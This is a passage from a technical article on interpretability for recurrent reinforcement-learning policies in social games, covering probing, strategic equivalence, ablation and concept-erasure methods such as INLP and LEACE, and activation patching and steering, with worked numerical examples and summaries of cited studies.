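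Encoding the partner's type can even help train an actor that ends up ignoring it, because each update depends on the difference between the return and the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts a return of 30 with every partner, nearly every action looks better than it is with a generous partner and worse than it is with a stingy one. These errors cancel out on average, but they make the updates noisier. A critic that adjusts its prediction to the partner's type removes most of this noise.

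If the partners are instead a mix of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, their past moves matter for the agent's action as well as for its prediction. Constant cooperation earns 30 with tit-for-tat, compared with 14 for constant defection, but earns nothing with a defector. An agent could cooperate in the first round and then repeat its partner's first move in every later round. It would earn 30 with tit-for-tat and 9 with a defector, or 19.5 on average if the two are equally common, whereas constant defection averages 12. A probe could decode the partner's type in both settings, so one could not tell from its score whether the actor had any use for that information.

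One remedy is to give the actor and critic separate networks and probe only the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines how this separation changes the information in each network. The agents trained on Procgen, a suite of 16 single-player games with program-generated levels. The table shows how the information in each part changed relative to a shared network for PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm.

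| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the idea that the actor keeps information that identifies actions, while the critic keeps information that predicts reward. Garcin and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The agent can act well if it can tell good parts from defective ones, but to predict its return it also needs to know how many parts are still to come.

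But information about future reward rose in the actor too, even though training the critic no longer changed the actor's layers. The researchers attribute this to the data the agent collects. The critic's predictions still influence which actions training reinforces, and so what the agent later observes. After separation, the observations contained more information about future reward, while the fraction of it that the actor's layers retained did not change significantly. A separate actor can therefore contain information about reward simply because its input does. In the game with generous and stingy partners, a separate recurrent actor would still observe every move its partner makes, and its hidden state could retain traces of them.

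Information about value may also help an actor. Two other algorithms in the study train the actor's layers to predict value, and they outperformed their simpler relatives when this extra training used large and varied batches of experience. The researchers attribute the benefit to value information that holds across levels. However, they estimated mutual information, which includes information that no linear probe could read, and none of the games has a partner. The study therefore supports the general mechanism but does not show how much social information a critic's training would add.

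### Partners who call for the same response

The generous and stingy partners differ in how much the agent can earn from them, but the best response to both is the same. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to define the minimum an agent must know about its partner. Two partner policies are *strategically equivalent* if they have exactly the same set of best responses. To choose well, an agent needs to know only which equivalence class its partner belongs to. For example, a driver has to know which side of the road others use, but not where they are going.

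A stricter version of the definition also requires the best responses to earn the same amount against both partners. It therefore separates the generous and stingy partners, which the first definition puts in the same class. The first definition describes the information an ideal actor needs, while the stricter one comes close to describing what an ideal critic needs.

Lauffer and colleagues computed these classes for small versions of Overcooked. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, two cooks have to put an onion and a tomato into the same pot while moving around a central island. The partner policies the researchers considered, all equilibrium strategies, fell into a single class, even though there seem to be many plans to agree on, such as who fetches which vegetable and which way each cook walks. The cooks can see each other and adjust as they go, so neither needs to know the other's policy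 in advance. In another kitchen, the tomato has to enter the pot exactly one step before the onion. There the partner policies formed two classes, one for each way of dividing the vegetables. The number rose to six when the researchers blocked the cooks' view of each other.

These results concern knowledge of the partner's policy. A cook in Coordination Ring still has to watch where its partner is standing, and a probe for the partner's position could find a variable that controls the cook's next step. A probe for the partner's general strategy could also succeed, perhaps because strategy affects position, but find something the cook doesn't need to use.

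The algorithms cover only games in which everyone receives the same reward, but the definition also applies to social dilemmas. Suppose that a partner cooperates with probability $a$ if the agent cooperated in the previous round and with probability $b$ if it defected. An agent that has been cooperating can gain $1 + a$ on average by defecting once, since defection earns 2 more against a cooperating partner and 1 more against a defecting one. In the next round the partner is then less likely to cooperate, which costs a cooperating agent $0.9 \times 3(a-b)$ in discounted reward. Steady cooperation is therefore a best response only if

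$$2.7\,(a - b) \ge 1 + a$$

Tit-for-tat has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ and meets the condition. No partner with $a = b$ can meet it, however generous. If two partners both have $a = 0.9$, but one has $b = 0.1$ and the other $b = 0.3$, steady cooperation is a best response to the first but not to the second. Yet both contribute 90% of the time as long as the agent cooperates. A policy could therefore encode their average contributions perfectly and still not identify which one it should keep cooperating with, because that depends on how each partner responds to defection.

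Strategic equivalence is a reason to expect an actor to ignore some information, but it doesn't guarantee that the actor will. Trained policies are rarely optimal and may respond to differences that should not matter. Even an optimal policy can respond to them when several actions are equally good. If walking clockwise and anticlockwise around the island works equally well, a cook could choose between them based on its partner's habits without losing any reward. Researchers can use the definition to identify which variables a good policy could ignore, but they can only show whether a particular policy ignores them by intervening.

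### Encoding a state and learning to act on it

An agent can also fail to act on information it needs. It may learn to tell what state the game is in without learning what to do in that state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measures these two abilities separately using *finite automata*, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a sequence of symbols. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the automaton's state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

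This set-up has no partner, but the experimenter knows the true state at every step and the best possible success rate, both of which are hard to obtain in a social game. Allchin computes the best possible rate by working backwards from the end of the episode. A policy's *normalised reward* is its success rate divided by this optimum. Its *probe gap* is the accuracy of a linear probe for the automaton's state minus the majority-class baseline. A separate test with labelled data confirmed that the recurrent architecture could represent the states.

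In one task the sequence has to end in 1000. Policies trained on this task had a probe gap of +0.62 but a normalised reward of only 0.41. Allchin calls this a *planning gap*, because the state is decodable but control is poor. Among nine tasks on which agents were clearly suboptimal, the probe gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, so low reward alone does not show whether the state is decodable.

A network may keep information its actions ignore because remembering it is easier to learn than using it. The state in this task depends on at most the last four symbols, which a recurrent network tends to retain anyway, so traces of recent input may account for much of the probe gap. To learn to use the state, the policy has to try different symbols in the same situation and find out which ones increase its reward. This is hard because it gets a single reward at the end of an episode of up to 32 steps,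 and it did not choose about half of the symbols. An agent in a repeated game faces a similar problem if its partner reacts only after several rounds and often acts at random.

A policy with a planning gap may be ignoring the state or using it badly. Allchin tested which was the case on a second task with a planning gap, in which the sequence has to end in 101. Allchin shifted the hidden state along the probe's direction for a different automaton state and checked whether the policy's preferred symbol changed to the correct one for that state. Across five policies trained from different random starting points, this happened in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for shifts of the same size in random directions. Two of the five policies were at the random level and three were above it.

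Training on the same reward can therefore produce policies that use a decodable state to very different degrees. The three policies above the random level clearly responded to the edit, though their control was poor. The two at the random level are the best candidates for encoding the state without using it, but this is not proven. The edit may instead have failed because the actor relies on a different direction from the probe's.

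Allchin also tested seven policies trained with an extra loss for predicting the automaton's true state. Edits to these policies produced the predicted symbol in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions. Although the extra loss only required the network to encode the state, the actor used it in all seven policies. An actor may well learn to use a useful variable when it is easily available in the hidden state.

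### Correlation with a variable that matters

A social variable can also be decodable because it is correlated with something the actor uses. In the two-unit example, a probe could predict the partner's generosity from the resource level even if the network kept no record of the partner. Experimenters would then be wrong to conclude that the network represents generosity. They can detect this error by testing the probe in games where generous and stingy partners are equally common at every resource level. If the probe relied only on the resource level, it will explain none of the variance in generosity in these games.

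### Does training remove what the actor does not need?

Training should arguably remove information that a network doesn't use. A hidden state has limited room, so storing an irrelevant fact about a partner leaves less of it for facts that affect reward. Irrelevant information can also interfere with the actor's choices, and training should reduce that interference. If so, a variable that is still easy to decode after long training probably serves some purpose.

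*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts and Bolland, 2022) provides evidence for this from reinforcement learning. Lambrechts and Bolland trained recurrent networks to predict the return from each possible action in environments where the agent could not observe the full state. During training, the hidden states gained information about variables that mattered for optimal control and lost information about variables that did not. Agents whose hidden states contained more of the relevant information also earned higher returns. The Overcooked agents fit this pattern to some extent, since Mon-Williams and colleagues could best decode a partner's speed when the agent could use it.

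However, a network that predicts returns has to keep all the information that affects them, even information that never changes which action is best. In the game with generous and stingy partners, such a network would need the partner's type to predict whether the return will be 46 or 14. Pressure to discard irrelevant information would therefore mostly affect facts that influence neither the best action nor the reward.

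The pressure to remove unused information may also be weak. In the two-unit policy, the actor gives zero weight to the partner's average contribution $u$, so the policy gradient for the weights that compute $u$ is zero. Training on reward therefore neither improves nor erases the record of $u$. Once the actor ignores a variable, only other factors, such as competition for space or a penalty on large weights, can remove it from the hidden state.

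Experiments on language tasks show how much information networks can keep that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present in new sentences, and did the same for networks trained on equally many unrestricted pairs. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after restricted training and 82.9% after unrestricted training, against 50% for guessing. They repeated the comparison with four kinds of network, and also for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Restricted training never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points.

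Most of this information came from the input. The networks started with word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text, and these vectors already reflect tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in the same network fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly equal after restricted and unrestricted training. The probes had a hidden layer, so these scores may overstate what a linear probe could recover.

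In a further test, the researchers used a property that could not help with the task. A network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained the letter *c* at a random later position. Its presence had no connection with the right answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When the researchers varied the network's size from 10 to 600 units, all sizes did about equally well on the task, but the *c* was harder to decode from the smaller networks, which had less room for useless information.

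These networks learned from labelled examples, which give a stronger and less noisy signal than reward. We don't know whether reward-trained policies discard more or less useless information. A noisier signal might remove it more slowly, but agents in simple games also tend to have small networks, which have less room for it. To compare the two effects, one could train the same policy with 16, 64 and 256 recurrent units against partners whose generosity never affects the best response. If limited room removes useless information, the partner's generosity should be hardest to decode from the smallest policy, even when all three play equally well.

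### How often it happens

Networks can encode variables without using them, but the evidence does not show how common this is in trained policies. The closest measurement for reinforcement learning is the test of five policies, two of which responded no more to edits than to random changes. Even if both ignored the state, two out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. All five policies also came from a single task, which Allchin examined because control on it was poor.

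A larger set of 153 randomly generated automata gives some indirect evidence. By Allchin's threshold, a linear probe recovered the state in 47 of them, but control was often still poor, with the policies for 21 of the 47 (45%) falling below 85% of the best possible reward. The experiment did not test whether those policies used the state. The policies for the other 26 probably did, because reward was high in only 2 of the 106 automata where the state was not decodable. The percentages also depend on the mix of tasks, since about two thirds of the automata required the agent to keep track of the entire sequence.

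Those 106 automata suggest that the opposite failure, in which a network doesn't learn to store information it needs, may be more common. In most of the tasks, training on reward did not produce a clearly decodable record of the state, even though the network had room for one and needed it to play well. An agent in a social dilemma may likewise fail to reciprocate because it never learned to track its partner.

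Studies of other networks report many unused variables. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Probes could decode many facts about the puzzles from the networks' internal states, but removing the directions the probes found had little effect on performance, or about as much effect as removing random directions. Huang and Chang found decodable but inactive information in the last layers of their counting network. By contrast, Allchin cites work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, in which the positions of the pieces are both linearly decodable and causally tied to the predictions.

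These studies cannot be combined into a single rate of how often networks ignore decodable variables. Researchers chose the variables, layers and tasks, often because they expected to find decodable information that the network did not use, and an intervention can fail because the experimenter changed the wrong direction. A fair estimate for social variables would require choosing the variables and games before any probing, training many policies from different starting points, and applying the same intervention to every decodable variable.

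## Removing a variable by ablation and erasure

Deleting a policy's record of its partner should change the policy's actions if it needs that record to choose them, but not if only the critic relies on it. In an *ablation* experiment, researchers freeze the trained weights, remove or neutralise part of the activations while the policy plays, and compare its behaviour with normal play. It is difficult to delete the record without also deleting something else.

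### Ablating single units

*Zero ablation* sets a unit's activation to 0, but 0 may itself carry information. For example, a variant of the two-unit policy that does reciprocate contributes with probability $\sigma(8u - 4)$, where $u$ is the partner's average contribution. With a partner whose average is 0.9, it contributes with probability 0.96. Setting $u$ to 0 lowers this to 0.02, because the network encodes a partner who has never given anything as $u = 0$. The ablation therefore replaces the partner's record with a false one instead of deleting it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, also warns that zero is an arbitrary value for a network's components.

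*Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over many episodes. If half of the partners are generous ($u = 0.9$) and half stingy ($u = 0.1$), the average is 0.5 and the policy contributes half of the time with everyone. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each position in a text, and in a game it makes sense to compute one for each round. Even so, $u$ is never 0.5 with these partners. *Resample ablation* avoids this by inserting the unit's value from another randomly chosen episode, which is realistic but unrelated to the current partner. *Optimal ablation* uses the constant that harms performance least, so a badly chosen constant cannot explain the remaining harm.

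The choice of replacement value also affects the rest of the network. In a transformer, all components add their outputs to a shared vector. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore push later components outside their normal range, and mean ablation is much less likely to do so. In a recurrent policy, every unit feeds into the next hidden state, so an unusual value can similarly spread from one time step to the next.

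### Removing a direction

Networks often spread a variable over many units. Researchers then remove a direction in the hidden state, such as the one a probe found. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 and let $h$ be the hidden state after subtracting its mean. The projection

$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

removes the part of $h$ that lies along $d$. Take $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $d \cdot h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and

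$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

A probe along $d$ now gives $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, as it would for any other hidden state. An actor that reads the hidden state along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ still gets 1. But an actor that reads only the first unit now gets 0.8 instead of 2, regardless of what it was using that unit for.

One projection may not be enough, because other directions can also predict the variable. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) fits a linear classifier, projects the activations to remove the directions it uses, and fits a new classifier to what is left. It repeats this until no classifier beats the majority-class baseline, which can require removing hundreds of directions.

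*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that needs no repetition. It is based on a proof that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the variable has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The mean activation vector is the same for every value of the variable.
- Every activation has zero covariance with the variable.

The first condition is the guarantee that experimenters want, and the third shows how to obtain it. The method computes

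$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. $P$ keeps only the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with the variable, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Of all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that meet the three conditions, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it removes at most one direction for a variable with two values. The proof covers categorical variables. For a numerical variable such as the partner's average contribution, zero covariance similarly means that no linear regression on the activations can explain any of its variance.

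The guarantee covers the losses usually minimised when fitting a probe. It does not cover nonlinear readouts, and it holds only for the distribution of activations used to fit the eraser.

### Amnesic probing and its correction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses decodable information. They removed six grammatical properties from its last layer, one at a time, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. The table shows their results when the input included the word to be predicted, a task on which the intact model scored 94%.

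| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
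| End of phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. For example, probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did no harm. This supports the view that decodable information can go unused, at least in the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the word and removed the boundaries from middle layers, accuracy did fall somewhat.

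The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only six properties and their order by damage exactly matches their order by number of directions removed. Removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional layer leaves little information of any kind, so the random control in the last column is especially important.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions. For grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results for those two properties are no evidence that BERT uses them. They then tried LEACE and *mean projection*, which removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest.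 Both methods removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions. Word accuracy fell by 4 to 29 percentage points, compared with 21 to 85 under INLP, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT does seem to depend on these properties, but much less than the INLP results suggested.

Both studies also restored the deleted property as an explicit label and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy after mean projection or LEACE then rose to about 97%. This shows that supplying the property is enough to make up for the damage, but not that the intact model used it in the same way, since retraining can create a new way of using it.

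### Completeness and selectivity

A good removal deletes the whole variable (*completeness*) and leaves other variables alone (*selectivity*). In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both with *validation probes* trained on separate data. They studied how BERT chooses between singular and plural verbs. The variable to remove was the subject's number, which determines the right verb, and the variable to leave alone was the number of the noun just before the verb. The two variables often match in ordinary sentences, so the researchers trained the validation probes on a sample in which the variables were independent.

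For a property with two values, completeness is 1 if the validation probe gives each value a probability of 50% after the removal and 0 if the probe is certain. Selectivity is 1 if the probe's output for the other property does not change. In BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.78 for selectivity and 0.33 for completeness, which means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. A related method, which uses the same kind of classifiers to push activations to the opposite value instead of deleting the property, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Stronger settings of each method generally changed both the target property and the other property more.

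Canby and colleagues suspect that removal itself causes the low completeness. The subject of an English sentence always has a number, so a "nullified" activation is unlike anything in the validation probe's training data, and the probe's output may mean little. A similar problem would arise in a repeated game, where the hidden state has no partner record before the first round but every normal state has one by round 20. Setting the record to another realistic value avoids this problem.

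### Two cases from reinforcement learning

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), recurrent policies navigate 10-by-10 mazes and observe only the nine squares around them. A policy keeps its hidden state across repeated attempts at the same maze. Starting from a blank hidden state, it typically takes about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a path. When the researchers started it with a hidden state from a policy that had already settled, it took about 50 steps.

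They then looked for the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the shape of the path, and replaced parts of the transplanted state with noise. Randomising only the best-correlated directions brought the typical time back to 250 steps. Randomising everything else left it at 50, a strong control showing that noise in the hidden state is not harmful in general. The policy therefore needs something in the best-correlated directions to use what it has learned about the maze. The experiment does not establish whether this is the position of the goal, the layout of the walls or a sequence of turns, since all of these help to determine the path.

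Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, removed variables from agents that fight as a team in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent's hidden state feeds into 16 "concept slots", and the agent estimates the value of its actions from these slots alone. Each slot mixes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector according to a probability $p$. The researchers labelled 11 slots by the part of the observation each was most closely tied to. In a battle of three units against five, they fixed $p$ at 0 for one slot at a time and played ten games.

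| Slot label | Win rate with the slot set to "absent" |
|---|---|
| None (intact agents) | 1.00 |
| Enemy 3; own state | 0.00 |
| Enemy 1; movement | 0.10 |
| Enemy 2; enemy 4; last action | 0.60 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 |
| Unit type | 0.80 |
| Teammate 1; teammate 2 | 0.90 |

The four collapses show that the agents cannot play normally with those slots fixed at "absent", but the labels do not explain the collapses well. All five enemies are the same kind of unit, yet the win rate ranges from 0.00 to 0.70 depending on which enemy's slot is set to "absent". This setting does not cleanly delete the slot's information, because both vectors in a slot depend on the hidden state. The slot can still pass on information, and it may misinform the agent about an enemy in front of it. Each slot also affects how much weight the others get. Forcing the slots to "present" lowered the win rate too, to 0.20 for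 enemy 1.

The two teammate slots are the closest to social variables, and agents with these slots switched off won nine of ten games. That result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, the agents rely on the slots.

An ablation is more informative if the experimenter predicts in advance which actions will change. Without its record of the partner, a reciprocating policy in Gathering should stop treating aggressive and peaceful partners differently, but it should still find apples. If it walks into walls, the ablation has removed more than the record. Win rates would not establish whether the policy used the record, even over thousands of games, because an agent can lose for many reasons.

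### When removal exaggerates use

Removing a variable can also damage whatever is correlated with it, even with a method as precise as LEACE. Take the original two-unit policy, which contributes with probability $\sigma(8v - 4)$ at resource level $v$ whatever its partner has done, and the same mix of games as before, with 80% generous partners in rich games ($v = 0.8$) and 20% in poor ones ($v = 0.2$). Let the partner's average $u$ be 0.9 for generous partners and 0.1 for stingy ones. Fitting LEACE to these games to erase generosity gives

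$$u' = 0.5, \qquad v' = v - 0.45\,(u - 0.5)$$

The resource level predicts generosity, so the method also has to subtract the correlated part of $v$. The erasure lowers the policy's contribution rate with generous partners from 75% to 58% and raises its rate with stingy ones from 25% to 42%. An experimenter could easily conclude that the policy had been reciprocating and that erasing its record of the partner had removed most of the effect.

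The erasure has made the policy sensitive to its partner. In rich games, it now contributes 72% of the time with generous partners and 98% with stingy ones, because $v'$ is 0.62 with generous partners and 0.98 with stingy ones. A probe could read generosity perfectly from $v'$ in rich games, although no linear regression can do so across all games. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes between erasing a variable overall and erasing it within each level of another variable that matters for the task. Fitting the eraser to games in which generous and stingy partners are equally common at every resource level fixes the problem here. LEACE then sets $u$ to 0.5 and leaves $v$ unchanged, and the policy behaves exactly as it did before the erasure.

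Experimenters cannot balance every variable, so they also need a control for general damage. They usually remove the same number of random directions, but this is a weak test when the number is small, because a random direction tends to carry little of the variation in a large network's activations, while a direction that separates generous from stingy partners may carry a lot. A fairer control would choose random directions whose removal changes the hidden state by a similar amount. Experimenters can then use validation probes for ordinary facts, such as the agent's position and the round number, to check what else the ablation has damaged.

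Resampling reduces the other main source of false positives, activations outside the normal range, but doesn't eliminate it. Each inserted value is realistic on its own, but the combination may not be. For instance, a unit that encodes ten defections in a row might be combined with a record of steady generosity.

### When removal misses use

Ablation can also fail to affect a policy that does use the variable. Suppose two units both store the partner's average and the policy contributes with probability $\sigma(8u_1 + 8u_2 - 8)$. With a generous partner ($u_1 = u_2 = 0.9$), this is 99.8%. Setting either unit to its mean of 0.5 lowers the probability only to 96%, so an experimenter who ablates one unit at a time would find that neither matters much. Ablating both lowers it to 50%. LEACE handles redundant copies when applied to the whole hidden state, because it removes every linear trace of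 the variable at once. It can miss nonlinear copies, so if erasure doesn't change the policy's behavior, this is convincing evidence that the policy doesn't use the variable only if a nonlinear validation probe can't find the variable afterwards.

Later layers can restore a variable that an earlier layer has lost. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. INLP had removed only linear information, so later layers could turn what remained back into a linearly readable form. After removal from one of the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. To prevent such recovery, *LEACE* proposes *concept scrubbing*, which erases the variable at each layer in turn.

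A recurrent policy can also rebuild the variable from its next observations. For example, a leaky unit that keeps half of its old value each round ($\lambda = 0.5$) returns to 0.85 within three rounds if an experimenter lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 and the partner keeps contributing 0.9. A true running average recovers far more slowly. After an edit in round 20, it makes up only half of the loss by round 40. Li and colleagues observed rapid recovery in settled policies, whose hidden states soon returned to their usual cycle after a disturbance. Randomising the path-related directions at the start had a lasting effect in their mazes, presumably because a policy that sees nine squares at a time cannot quickly recover information about the rest of the maze.

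The control is to repeat the ablation at every time step, either before or after the network adds the new observation. If the experimenter edits $h_{t-1}$ before the update, the actor still receives the partner's latest move, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. Editing $h_t$ just before the actor reads it removes the latest move as well. Running both versions distinguishes a policy that reacts to the last move from one that relies on a longer record. In some designs the actor also receives the current observation directly, so the experimenter has to hide the partner's move there too.

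### Letting the game continue

An *open-loop* test replays a recorded game and measures how the ablation changes the action probabilities at each step, without letting the new actions affect the game. In a *closed-loop* test, the new actions change what both players see next. Suppose an ablation makes a tit-for-tat policy defect in 5% of the rounds in which it would otherwise cooperate, and its partner also plays tit-for-tat. On a recording of steady cooperation, the ablated policy cooperates 95% of the time in every round. In a live game, the partner copies each defection and the policy then copies the partner, so the policy's cooperation rate drops to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, by round 20 and keeps falling.

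Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, used a closed-loop design that would also suit reinforcement learning policies. Their language-model agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages before acting in each round. The researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations after messages that proposed mutual benefit and activations after messages that put the sender first. They balanced the two sets by the partner's last move so that the direction would not just encode that move. They then projected the direction out at every choice of action, let the game continue, and paired each ablated game with a normal one with the same framing and random seed. They did not repeat the closed-loop games with random directions, so, as they acknowledge, their results show that play is sensitive to the removal,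 but not that it is sensitive to this direction in particular.

Researchers need both kinds of test. The closed-loop test measures how much the ablation matters in the game, but after the first changed action it mixes the effect of the missing variable with the effect of a different history. The open-loop test isolates the direct effect on each choice. Closed-loop play can also invalidate LEACE's guarantee. If the experimenter fitted the eraser to mostly cooperative histories and the ablation leads to mutual defection, they have to rerun the validation probes on the ablated games.

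### Need without meaning

An ablation that passes these controls can show that a policy needs the removed information to act as it normally does. But if validation probes no longer detect any trace of the partner's record at any time step, and the policy still treats generous and stingy partners exactly as before, then its treatment of them does not depend on that record.

But a policy can depend on a variable without using it in the way the variable's name suggests. For example, a reciprocator might contribute with probability $\sigma(8u - 4)$ and an exploiter with probability $\sigma(4 - 8u)$, where $u$ is the partner's average. The reciprocator contributes 96% of the time with generous partners and 4% with stingy ones, and the exploiter does the reverse. Mean ablation brings both to 50% with everyone. Behaviour changes by the same amount in both policies, so they depend equally on the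 partner's average by this measure, even though only the reciprocator rewards generosity.

Observing normal play can distinguish some policies but not others. If generous partners always ended up poor in the training games, a policy that gives to poor partners would look like one that reciprocates generosity. Erasing the direction that separates generous from stingy partners would remove the difference in how either policy treats them, so ablation cannot show whether the direction encodes how much a partner has given or how little it has left. Ablation also cannot show whether a policy would give slightly more to a slightly more generous partner. To test this, experimenters have to set the encoded average to particular values, for example by activation patching, and check whether the policy's contributions rise and fall with it.

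## Overwriting a variable by activation patching and steering

Overwriting a policy's record of its partner with a chosen value is a stronger test than deleting the record, because the experimenter can predict from the variable's meaning how the actions should change. The table shows how often three of the policies described above contribute when the experimenter sets the encoded average $u$ to different values. The reciprocator gives more to generous partners, the exploiter gives more to stingy ones, and the two-unit policy responds only to the resource level (here $v = 0.8$).

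| Encoded average set to | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 4% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| **Exploiter** | 96% | 83% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| **Two-unit policy** | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Overwriting the variable moves the reciprocator and the exploiter in opposite directions, whereas ablation changes both by the same amount. In a trained network, however, experimenters must first find where the variable is encoded. They can go wrong by editing a direction that the network does not use, or by producing an effect that never occurs in normal play.

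### Ways to overwrite a variable

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". An experimenter records one component's activation on this prompt, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same component's activation with the recorded one. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. The *source* run supplies the activation, and the *base* run receives it.

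For a recurrent policy, the source could be a game with a generous partner and the base a game with a stingy one. Copying the whole hidden state from the source to the base shows little about whether the policy uses the partner's generosity. The actor chooses its action from $h_t$ alone, so after the copy it acts as it did in the source game, whatever information it uses. For example, if the source game is rich ($u = 0.9$, $v = 0.8$) and the base game is poor ($u = 0.1$, $v = 0.2$), copying the whole state raises the two-unit policy's contribution probability from 8% to 92%, although that policy ignores its partner. The test becomes informative if, apart from the partner's generosity, the two games match in everything that could affect the action, such as the resource level and the round number.

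A more selective method exchanges a single coordinate. Let $v$ now be a direction of length 1 in the hidden state. The edit is

$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{src}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

An *interchange intervention* replaces the part of the hidden state along $v$ with its value from the source and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. In the example, patching along the first unit's direction gives $h' = (0.9, 0.2)$. The two-unit policy still contributes 8% of the time, while a reciprocator's contribution rate would rise from 4% to 96%. As with resample ablation, the inserted value is realistic, but its combination with the rest of the hidden state may not be.

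*Steering* needs no source game. The simplest version adds a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activations. A more controlled version makes the smallest change that brings the probe's output to a target $\alpha$. For a probe with weights $p$ (leaving out the intercept), this is

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha - p \cdot h}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,p$$

With $p = (3, 4)$ and $h = (1, 0.5)$, the probe's output is 5. The edit raises this to 10 by moving the hidden state to $(1.6, 1.3)$. Steering lets an experimenter try many values of the encoded average, including values that no real game would produce.

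All of these edits require a direction, which need not come from a probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for the direction along which exchanging values has the predicted effect on the output. The paper's smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28).

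Copying the first unit's value of 0.60 into the (0, 1) run leaves the answer "false", because 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. If the first unit held the first input, this copy would have made the answer "true". An interchange along the direction (0.94, 0.34) makes the answer "true", because it changes the hidden values to (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88. The network therefore encodes the first input separately, but along a direction that runs across both units.

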